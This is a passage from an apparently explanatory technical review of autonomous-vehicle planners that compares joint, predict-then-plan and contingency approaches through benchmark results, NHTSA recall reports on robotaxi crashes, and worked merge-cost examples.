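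One of those differences is that the cautious planner had privileged information. It received possible paths from the same script that generated the training drives, rather than forecasts from the network. Rhinehart and colleagues describe it as a best case for an underconfident planner, equivalent to having a perfect model. Its 90 arrivals in 90 runs therefore don't show how an ordinary predict-then-plan system would do.

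Its score of zero on the stricter standard doesn't necessarily mean it was less safe. In the left turn, it waited outside the junction until the oncoming car had passed, so it was always slower than the expert, who moved in early. Someone who cared only about avoiding collisions might well prefer it to every other planner in the table, including the contingent one.

The other car's script matters even more. Hagedorn and colleagues themselves call this benchmark "simplistic" because it has only a few scenarios with hard-coded behaviour. The script sets once whether the car yields, whereas a real driver might refuse at first and then brake hard, or start to yield and change their mind. The contingent planner also had an advantage because the tests used the same kinds of scripted driver as its training and changed only the location.

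The joint planner's failure rate depends on how often the other car is scripted not to yield. If the planner met the stricter standard nearly every time the other car yielded, then the other car yielded in only about a third of the runs. With drivers who yield nine times out of ten, the same planner might have a near-collision in about one run in ten. That rate would be much lower, but still far too high for a car that makes several such turns a day.

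The gap between 30 and 82 successes is far too large to be chance, so more runs of the same kind wouldn't add much. It is unclear whether three scripted tasks with two cars resemble traffic. The experiment shows that a joint planner can make this mistake repeatedly, even when it replans often and uses a forecasting network trained on examples of refusals, but it can't show how often the mistake would happen on a road.

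### Replayed traffic, where nobody yields

Later closed-loop tests are larger, but many use simulated drivers who are unusually cooperative or don't react at all. Even when the simulated cars in the nuPlan benchmark react to the ego vehicle, the pedestrians and cyclists don't. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a paper on the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The benchmark therefore leaves out the reactions of the road users who might be least likely to do what a joint planner has chosen for them.

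Replayed traffic provides a crude test of reliance on cooperation, because a car that follows its recorded path can't make room for the ego vehicle. If joint planners depend heavily on others yielding, they should do worse in replayed traffic than in reactive traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues published both scores, out of 100, for a set of difficult scenes in *Driving is a Game*:

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Rule-based reactive traffic |
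|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer | Joint | 68.7 | 67.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Joint | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Predict-then-plan | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Bayesian Iterative Best Response | Mutual influence | 73.0 | 79.6 |

The joint planners did slightly or clearly better when nobody reacted to them, the opposite of what the criticism predicts. But both are networks trained on recorded driving, and the recorded traffic had already reacted to the human whose place the ego vehicle takes. A network that drives much as that human did will find gaps where it predicts them. The comparison also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the benchmark was built from the scenes in which that planner had performed worst. These figures are therefore weak evidence in favour of joint planning, though they show that a planner's label isn't enough to predict how it will behave among drivers who don't react.

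Lane changes in dense traffic are a more relevant test. In the 30 simulated lane changes described earlier, GameFormer scored 38.0, far below Bayesian Iterative Best Response, and Diffusion Planner scored 29.8, although all the planners replanned ten times a second. These low scores may have more to do with imitating recorded drives, which contain few hard lane changes, than with choosing everyone's trajectory together. PlanTF, an imitation network that Distelzweig and colleagues list as not integrating prediction and planning, scored 37.7, almost the same as GameFormer. PDM-Closed, which forecasts that every other car will keep its speed, scored 54.1.

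### A closer comparison, and its problem

*CoPlanner* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause, with a comparison in which a contingency-aware design replaces Diffusion Planner. On a standard set of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the overall score rose from 75.3 to 79.0 and the collision score from 95.6 to 96.1.

The direction of the result fits the criticism of joint planning, but the gain in collision avoidance is tiny, and the test scenes are mostly ordinary ones with drivers who react to the ego vehicle. Distelzweig and colleagues report a score of 82.8 for Diffusion Planner on what appears to be the same test. This differs from the other published score for that planner by about twice the improvement that *CoPlanner* reports, so differences in training or set-up could easily hide or mimic the effect of joint optimisation.

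The choice of simulated drivers can even reverse the ranking of planners. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based drivers with learned ones. On the difficult scenes, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 and PlanTF rose from 60.3 to 73.4. Yet with the different learned drivers used by Distelzweig and colleagues, PDM-Closed scored 74.0 and PlanTF only 57.5. Both sets of learned drivers are supposed to resemble people, and until researchers know which one does, a planner's score among learned drivers is a poor guide to how it would cope with people who refuse to yield.

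### Drivers who break the rules or attack

Some recent tests make other road users uncooperative on purpose. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) tested planners among jaywalkers and drivers who ran red lights. It reports that all its baselines scored between 91% and 92% on the usual nuPlan test. In the harder scenes, scores for several ways of handling risk ranged from 66.2% to 83.5%. Ordinary tests can therefore hide large differences in how planners deal with people who don't cooperate.

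*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) generates attacking drivers, whose movements lead to a crash, and tests three planners against them. A simple car-following planner collided less often because it treated the attacker as a vehicle ahead and braked early. PDM, which compares several manoeuvres before choosing one, collided more often. These results favour early caution, but a driver who steers into the ego vehicle is much rarer than one who keeps going. A joint planner's crash in such a test would therefore be weak evidence that it relies too heavily on ordinary drivers to yield.

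Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, study how a planner can find out whether a driver is cooperative. For each candidate ego plan, their planner samples several ways the other drivers might react and averages the cost over them. In closed-loop simulation, it was safer and more efficient than predict-then-plan systems and than planners that model reactions without probing for them. Neither comparison includes a planner that chooses everyone's trajectory by minimising one joint cost.

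None of these later tests isolates joint optimisation as the cause of a collision. Hagedorn and colleagues noted in 2024 that no comprehensive benchmark compared ways of combining prediction and planning in interactive traffic. Tests since then have mostly compared whole systems that differ in many ways.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) runs planners through the same scenes twice and changes only the other drivers, who behave normally in one version and include up to two adversaries in the other. Researchers could fairly easily adapt this design by replacing the adversaries with drivers who refuse to yield in a set share of encounters, say 5%, 20% and 50%. They could then compare two planners with the same forecasting network, candidate trajectories and cost function, one that picks the scene with the lowest joint cost and one that averages over possible reactions. If the criticism is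 right, the joint planner's collisions should rise roughly with the share of refusals, while the other planner should instead wait more often.

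## Road crashes in which the car misjudged what others would do

Automated cars have also crashed on public roads after their software wrongly predicted what someone else would do. Most of the documented cases come from recall reports, which companies write themselves and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For a self-driving fleet, a recall usually means a software update, which the company has often installed before it files the report. These reports are useful because the company can check in its logs what the software predicted, but the company also has a reason to present the crash favourably.

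### Expecting a bus to yield

In February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, moved over to get around sandbags as a city bus approached from behind. In its report for that month, reproduced on the website techyes, Google said the software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The bus kept going, and the front left of the car hit the side of the bus. The car was moving at about 3 km/h and the bus at 24 km/h, according to the Associated Press, and nobody was hurt.

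This case is the closest one here to the merge in earlier sections. Google's test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow or stop. Google supposed that the bus driver expected the car to stay put. If so, each side acted sensibly given what it expected of the other, but their expectations belonged to different equilibria.

Given the braking figures used in the previous section, a car at 3 km/h can stop within about half a metre, so stopping distance was hardly the problem. Until just before contact, the software probably kept predicting that the bus would yield.

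Associated Press' *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (2016) reported that Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield. The change corrects the software's estimate of how other drivers will behave, but whether it makes the car wait depends on how the planner uses that estimate.

A crash in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 may be a similar case. Police officers were directing traffic at a junction. A driverless car run by Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, stopped, then moved forward after cross traffic had cleared. An officer had directed another car to enter from the side, and the two collided. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), gives the Waymo car's speed as 13 km/h and lists no injuries.

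This appears to be the crash that prompted a recall Waymo filed in November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* adds that the junction looked clear to the car when it moved off. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

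None of these accounts describes what the software predicted about the other car. It may have predicted that the car would wait, or it may have failed to detect the car and stopped applying the officer's instruction. Only in the first case would it have wrongly predicted that the other car would yield.

### Expecting a car to take the space

Two other crashes happened after the software predicted that another driver would move into the car's path. A planner that relies too heavily on such a prediction can choose a dangerous manoeuvre, even if the prediction seems cautious.

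In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. An oncoming car was travelling at about 64 km/h, where the limit was 40 km/h, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise wrote that its software predicted the other car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard in the middle of its turn. The other car instead left its lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

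Cruise's report does not mention injuries, but CarSifu's *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* reported that the crash injured two people. CNN's *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (2022) called the passenger injuries minor. The police considered the other driver most at fault, for speeding in a turn-only lane. Cruise stopped its cars from making such left turns until it updated the software on 6 July, and concluded that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise filed the recall of 80 vehicles after NHTSA suggested it, according to the company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022).

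The software may not have treated the right turn as certain. Cruise wrote that the car had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. That could describe a planner that considered both paths and accepted a side impact to avoid a head-on one. Cruise also acknowledged that the software may not have predicted the other car's path correctly or reacted quickly enough when that path changed.

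A crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 is a clearer case of false certainty. A passenger car was edging out of a driveway towards the lane of a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. The robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would keep moving, but the car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided (Carrier Management, 2025). The robotaxi was empty, and nobody was hurt.

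In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox described the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would enter the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the car stopped. Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 64 km/h. At that speed, a car with the half-second response and hard braking assumed earlier needs about 36 metres to stop, so it has to detect a wrong prediction about two seconds before the point of conflict. Zoox updated all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

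In the merge, the danger is a driver who refuses to yield. In Las Vegas the other driver yielded and the cars still collided, so making every prediction more pessimistic would not prevent this type of crash. The robotaxi needed a path that was safe whether the other car stopped or continued.

### When the model overrides what the sensors see

Two more crashes involved vehicles that moved in unusual ways. In March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section then hid the front one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explained that the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, so the car braked too late.

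Cruise traced the fault to a software release from January and installed a correction two days after the crash, in a recall that covered 300 vehicles. The report doesn't mention any injuries. Although the rear of the bus was in plain view, the software relied more on its assumption about the part it couldn't see. Replanning can correct a wrong forecast only if the software gives new observations enough weight.

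In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in a different lane from the tow truck. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither crash injured anyone, and neither Waymo car had riders. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the crashes to its software, which wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

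Waymo doesn't specify where the software predicted the pickup would go. Plausibly, it predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was pointing, as almost every other vehicle does. Waymo updated the software between 20 December and 12 January, and the recall covered 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

The second contact shows a risk of running the same software in every car. If one human driver misjudges a strange vehicle, that is only weak evidence that the next driver will, but two cars with the same behaviour model are likely to make the same mistake. Shared software also has an advantage, since a single update can correct the error across the fleet.

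### A school bus that seemed to want to move

A wrong prediction can also make a car drive dangerously without hitting anything. After a software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' intentions, some stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. The cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software had classified the car as being in the way of the bus or another such vehicle.

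This resembles the courtesy terms described earlier, because the car's software took another road user's delay into account. But waiting does not delay a parked school bus, and it makes the children crossing the road safer. The feature made the car less safe because the software misjudged what the bus was about to do.

Waymo knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. It updated the 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025, but the problem seems to have continued. School officials in Austin reported at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reported that most of the violations under review happened after the update.

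### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

The only death among these cases came on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its predictions changed as follows:

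| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
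| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. When it briefly kept classifying her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, it assumed she would travel along that lane.

The NTSB notes elsewhere in its report that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, but only for a person it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. By default, it did not treat crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and in Tempe it never consistently classified the person crossing as a pedestrian.

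The car was travelling at about 72 km/h before the crash and hit her at 63 km/h. On the figures in the previous section, it needed to recognise the danger at least 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time, but it did so only 1.2 seconds before. Uber had also designed the software to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid needless hard stops, and not to brake fully if a crash was unavoidable.

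The wrong prediction was only one of several causes. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at her phone instead of the road, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

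Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and braked as hard as allowed even when that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator in each car.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. According to Waymo, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, the car detected the child immediately and braked from 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact. Until the child appeared, the software may have had no pedestrian whose movements it could predict. A reasonable criticism is that a car near a school should expect children behind parked vehicles and slow down in advance. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations.

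### Braking and the driver behind

A simple rule to brake whenever the car is uncertain can also lead to crashes, because safe braking depends on how other drivers respond. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle ran into the back of it. The motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, according to the chronology that Zoox gave NHTSA. Cruise acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking could raise the risk of rear-end collisions.

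Zoox cars sometimes crossed lane lines near junctions and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox warned that an oncoming road user might not notice or react.

These crashes may be more common than the ones in which the automated car drives into someone. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unexpected braking, and human-driven cars also get hit from behind.

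### Why these crashes don't convict joint optimisation

None of the documents on these crashes identifies the car's planner as jointly optimising over all road users. The NTSB describes Uber's method in enough detail to classify it as predict-then-plan. The software predicted each object's path from its usual goal and past movement, then changed the car's plan if that path crossed the car's. Uber's crash, the only fatal one, therefore involved the approach that critics of joint planning usually regard as too cautious.

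The direction of each error gives a little more information, because a joint planner that fails in the way its critics describe would probably predict that others will move in ways that let the car keep going.

| Crash | What the software expected | Would that have let the car carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Bus yields | Yes |
| Uber, 2018 | Pedestrian stays still or moves along the next lane | Yes |
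| Cruise, 2022 | Oncoming car turns into its path | No |
| Cruise, 2023 | Bus ahead keeps moving | Yes |
| Waymo, 2023 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Zoox, 2025 | Car pulls into its lane | No |

Three of the six errors fit the kind that critics attribute to joint planners, but two of those have other explanations. Uber's error came from its system's classifications, and Cruise's came from its system's assumption about the hidden front of the bus. Only Google's looks like the error critics describe. Google explained it by saying that its car was ahead of the bus, which suggests the car was following an ordinary rule about who gives way. A predict-then-plan system could contain the same rule.

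To settle the matter, investigators would need details that companies rarely publish, including the forecast made before the planning stage and the path that the final plan assigned to the bus. If the forecast already had the bus slowing, the error was in the forecast. If the bus slowed only in the final plan, the planner introduced the error, and investigators could check its code to see whether it was minimising a joint cost or predicting a reaction.

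Crash reports also leave out harmless wrong predictions and cases where the other driver yielded as expected. Cruise counted one incident like its 2022 crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. That figure doesn't show how often the software mispredicted an oncoming car, because other drivers may have braked or the Cruise car may have replanned in time.

### The overall safety record

Waymo has by far the most relevant driving record, with more than 10 million miles reported without a human driver by February 2024. Its recalls have since grown from 444 vehicles to 4,488, so its total mileage is surely far higher now. According to company figures that BGR reported in late 2025, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

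Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on which human drivers it used for comparison. But even if the true human injury-crash rate were half Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 60% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A handful of recalls is therefore weak evidence that mispredicting other road users makes Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers overall.

Injury statistics miss dangerous driving that injures no one. They don't include the cars that passed school buses, or the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Those 11 incidents led California to bar Waymo cars from its freeways.

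The overall rate also includes crashes from every cause, even those that were entirely another driver's fault, so an 80% reduction is possible whether wrong predictions caused most of the remaining injury crashes or almost none.

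## Planning for several possible reactions

In the merge table, the ego vehicle can only merge or wait. A human driver would often instead edge towards the line, watch the car in the next lane, and finish the merge only if that car slowed down.

Suppose edging over costs the ego vehicle 2 if the other driver yields, because it merges slightly later than it could have. If the driver doesn't yield, it costs 6, because the ego vehicle has to move back and then wait. As before, p is the probability that the other driver keeps their speed. The average costs are

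merging at once: 1 + 99p

waiting: 6 − p

edging over: 2 × (1 − p) + 6 × p = 2 + 4p

Edging over is better than merging at once when p is above about 1%, and better than waiting when p is below 80%.

| p | Merge at once | Edge over | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 30% | 30.7 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 90% | 90.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

If the ego vehicle can only merge or wait, its choice depends on whether p is above or below 5%. With a branching plan as another option, any estimate of p between 1% and 80% leads to the same choice, so the vehicle can plan with quite poor forecasts of whether a driver will yield.

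But the ego vehicle must also recognise a refusal in time to move back. Suppose it misses a fraction m of refusals, and each miss leads to a collision that costs 100. The average cost of edging over rises to 2 + 4p + 94mp. With p at 30%, edging over has a lower average cost than waiting only if m is below about 9%. If a collision costs 1,000, m has to be below about 0.8%.

### Choosing a policy instead of a path

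The contingent planner of Rhinehart and colleagues plans for several possible reactions by choosing a policy, a rule that gives the ego vehicle's next position based on what everyone has done so far. It did far better than the joint planner in their simulator tests.

The rule comes from the forecasting network. At each step, the network uses everyone's earlier positions to compute an average next position μ for each vehicle and a spread σ. The vehicle's next position is

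x = μ + σz

where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. To make a forecast, the network draws z at random for every vehicle. To make a plan, the contingent planner chooses z for the ego vehicle and leaves it random for everyone else.

Suppose the planner chooses z = 0.5 for one step, and σ is 1 metre. If the other car has slowed by then, μ might be 10 metres ahead, so the ego vehicle moves 10.5 metres. If the other car hasn't slowed, μ might be only 6 metres ahead, so the ego vehicle moves 6.5 metres. The same z therefore gives a different movement in each future, and the plan can branch at every step without the planner listing the branches.

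The planner looks for the values of z that maximise

E[ log q(x | o) + log N(e; g, I) + log δ(x) ]

These are the three terms of the joint objective in the earlier section: how likely the scene is, how close the ego vehicle gets to its goal, and whether the scene breaks a constraint. The average is over the other drivers' random choices. The joint planner maximises the same terms over everyone's positions, so in effect it also chooses the other drivers' z. With one other car and a horizon of 30 steps, the contingent planner sets 60 numbers and the joint planner sets 120.

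With an unadjusted constraint term, a single colliding sample, however rare, would make a plan's average minus infinity and rule out the plan. Rhinehart and colleagues replace minus infinity with a large negative number. An engineer has to choose this number, which serves the same purpose as the 100 in the merge table.

The planner picks one set of z values for all futures, so it can't adjust the ego vehicle's response to a refusal separately from its response to a yield. The difference between the two responses comes from μ, which the network learned from recordings. If the drivers in those recordings seldom backed out, the ego vehicle may not back out either.

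### Trees of reactions

Other planners, such as tree-structured policy planning (TPP) and its successor DTPP, list the branches explicitly. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, TPP samples possible movements of the ego vehicle and forecasts several reactions to each. It then repeats this from each resulting scene, which produces a tree.

TPP chooses a plan by working backwards from the ends of the tree. In the merge, if the driver has yielded, the ego vehicle's best option is to finish merging, at a cost of 2. If the driver has refused, the ego vehicle's best option is to move back, at a cost of 6. With p at 30%, the average cost is 3.2. The planner takes the lowest cost wherever the ego vehicle has a choice, and the average wherever the other driver does. A joint planner would take the lowest cost in both places, as if the ego vehicle could make the other driver's choice too.

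If a tree has five ego movements and four reactions at every stage, each stage multiplies the number of scenes by 20, giving 400 scenes after two stages and 160,000 after four. TPP and DTPP therefore stop after two stages. DTPP forecasts five scenes in the first stage and six from each of those in the second, which gives 30. It also discards some branches to save computation.

A two-stage plan has only one point at which the ego vehicle can respond to what it has seen. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, calls this the branching time. It has to be late enough for the other driver to have shown what they will do, but early enough for the ego vehicle to back out. At 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle in the earlier left-turn example needed at least 1.33 seconds' warning to stop before the conflict point, so a plan that branched one second before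 that point would leave it too little time to stop.

The same review distinguishes passive contingency planning, in which the forecast probabilities don't depend on the ego plan, from active contingency planning, in which they do. Suppose p is 85% while the ego vehicle stays in its lane. A passive planner waits, because waiting has a cost of 5.15 and edging over has a cost of 5.4. But if the sight of the ego vehicle edging over would reduce p to 60%, the cost of edging over is only 4.4, and an active planner would edge over.

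### Preparing for the worst case

A planner can also ignore probabilities and prepare for the worst. Hagedorn and colleagues write this as choosing the ego plan i that minimises

maxⱼ c(i, j)

where c(i, j) is the cost of plan i if future j happens. In the merge table, the worst possible cost is 100 for merging at once and 6 for either edging over or waiting. A worst-case planner therefore has no reason to edge over, even if 99 drivers in 100 would yield.

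Some planners compromise by minimising

maxⱼ c_short(i, j) + Eⱼ[ c_long(i, j) ]

The first term is the worst cost over the next moment, and the second is the average cost after that. They differ because the ego vehicle must be safe in every forecast future for the next moment, but can replan before the later part arrives.

This works only if the short-term part ends at the right time. Suppose it lasts one second, during which the ego vehicle only drifts towards the line. No future contains a collision in that second, so the first term doesn't penalise merging immediately. The collision that follows a refusal falls in the long-term part, where the planner multiplies its cost by p. If p is 0.5%, the planner commits to the merge. To be safe against a refusal, it would also have to check that the ego vehicle can still abandon the merge when the first second ends.

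The "worst case" is also only the worst of the futures on the planner's list. If the forecasting network doesn't produce a future in which the driver refuses, neither formula allows for one.

### Caution against computing time

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these approaches on one simulated ramp merge. Each planner drove the merge 600 times, half with another driver who tended to yield and half with one who tended to speed up.

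| Planner | Merged in front | Time to finish | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 0.047 s |
| Tree, other driver doesn't react | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 0.324 s |
| Tree, other driver reacts | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 0.431 s |
| Tree, with a reward for probing | 47.3% | 4.62 s | 0.434 s |
| Tree that updates its beliefs about the driver | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 1.148 s |

No planner collided. Only half the drivers were inclined to yield, so a planner that merged in front of all of them and no others would have merged in front 50% of the time. The last two planners came close to that, while the worst-case planner almost never merged in front. The worst-case planner also gave a rougher ride than the planner that updates its beliefs, with its hardest braking or acceleration averaging 3.4 metres per second squared, compared with 0.9.

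The test was unusually favourable to the planners that model reactions. The simulated driver followed the same formula that those planners used to forecast reactions, and was always one of two types that they accounted for. Real drivers would be harder to predict, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety on real roads.

The planners were supposed to produce a new plan every 0.05 seconds. If the computing times in the table are per plan, as they seem to be, only the worst-case planner was fast enough. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose which planner to use at each moment. It chose the worst-case planner 56% of the time, the reacting tree 42% and the belief-updating tree only 1.4%. This combination merged in front in 44.8% of runs and cut the average computing time to 0.313 seconds.

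Switching between planners makes sense because close interaction is rare. Naumann and Stiller cite a study of German traffic in which each road user acted cooperatively only about once an hour. But an average computing time can be misleading, because the slowest planner runs when the ego vehicle needs to find out what a driver will do. At 10 metres per second, the car travels more than 11 metres while that planner computes.

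### Safeguards for a joint planner

Engineers can also keep a joint planner and check its output. Naumann and Stiller's check, which they call "plan B", accepts a joint solution only if it leaves the ego vehicle an escape.

The check is simple because the program fixes each car's path in advance. If the other car is due to go first, it can cause a collision only by slowing down, so the ego vehicle must be able to stop before the shared area. If the ego vehicle is due to go first, the other car can cause a collision only by speeding up, so the ego vehicle must be able to either stay ahead or stop in time. The escape manoeuvre may be uncomfortable, since the ego vehicle will rarely need it. If no solution passes the check, the ego vehicle makes an emergency stop.

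In the merge, plan B makes the joint solution much like edging over. This is much better than a bare joint minimum, but it still ignores p. If nine drivers in ten refuse, the ego vehicle keeps edging over and backing out, at an average cost of 5.6, when waiting would cost 5.1. The later version of the program partly addresses this by estimating whether the other driver is complying.

Plan B assumes that everyone obeys the traffic rules when they physically can. If the ego vehicle has to give way, its escape must work whatever the other driver does. If it has priority, or no rule applies, the escape only has to work when others follow the rules. A driver who runs a stop sign or swerves out of their lane may therefore hit the ego vehicle.

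Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets minimum distances that a car must keep under any planner. For two cars in one lane, the minimum gap is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

where v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the rear driver takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. It also assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B.

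If the ego vehicle merges in front of another car, its safety depends on what it assumes about the driver behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be about 14 metres if the driver behind responds within half a second, but about 42 metres if they are looking at a phone and take two seconds. A car that required 42 metres would hardly ever merge in dense traffic, but a 14-metre gap does not protect it from the driver with the phone. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety mainly aims to ensure that the car is never responsible for a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one.

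Reachable-set methods make fewer assumptions about how people behave. A reachable set contains every position a road user could get to by a certain time, within limits on speed and acceleration. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second might be able to accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared or brake at up to 8. It would then be 6 to 11.5 metres ahead after one second, and about 6 to 43.5 metres ahead after three. An ego vehicle that had to keep its whole plan out of such regions would soon be unable to proceed. A common solution is to require only that the ego vehicle can always stop without entering them.

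This approach works especially well for people the car can't see, such as a child behind a parked van. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) combines reachable sets with a tree planner that has branches for a hidden road user appearing and for the view turning out to be clear. The car can then slow down early instead of braking suddenly when a separate safety system intervenes. The paper reports that this made the car's behaviour smoother while keeping its guarantee against collisions.

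That guarantee holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits. If the planner assumes that pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second, a running child is outside the set. Stopping also doesn't protect the ego vehicle from being hit from behind. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* doesn't yet use forecasts that depend on the ego plan, so it can't take advantage of a driver who would make room.

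### One reaction for each intention

*INTERACT*, by Distelzweig and colleagues, drops the shared objective that they criticise in joint planners. It forecasts how other road users would react to each of five ego intentions, then improves the ego trajectory within each one.

1. The planner builds candidate trajectories from the map, using the ego vehicle's lane and its neighbours at five target speeds. It keeps five that differ widely, which it treats as separate intentions.
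2. For each intention, the forecasting network SMART simulates the traffic half a second at a time while the ego vehicle follows the candidate. Other vehicles respond only to what the ego vehicle has already done, so the forecast avoids the ordering error described earlier.
3. The planner tries 24 variations on each candidate, keeps the best six, and draws 24 more that resemble them. It does this for ten rounds.
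4. The ego vehicle follows the trajectory with the best score.

The planner doesn't update the forecast during the third step, because that would take too long. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that drivers react to what the ego vehicle seems to intend, and that small changes in how it moves make little difference. To keep the changes small, the planner maximises

score − λ × average distance from the original candidate

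with λ set to 0.1. When they removed the penalty, the ego vehicle made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on difficult scenes and 6.7 in lane changes. The optimiser had moved towards plans that looked good only because the forecast no longer matched them. A joint planner has a similar fault in a stronger form, since it can change the forecast itself.

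On the 30 simulated lane changes described earlier, where other drivers react to the ego vehicle, *INTERACT* scored 89.1 out of 100. The best earlier planner, a version of Bayesian Iterative Best Response, scored 84.5. *INTERACT* had no at-fault collisions, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 10%. It also led on the set of difficult scenes, 85.3 to 83.0.

On 80 hand-built scenes with unusual hazards, *INTERACT* scored 58.3, below the 70.9 of TerraZero, a driving network trained by self-play. On the full set of 335 such scenes, *INTERACT* scored higher, with 79.1 to TerraZero's 71.3.

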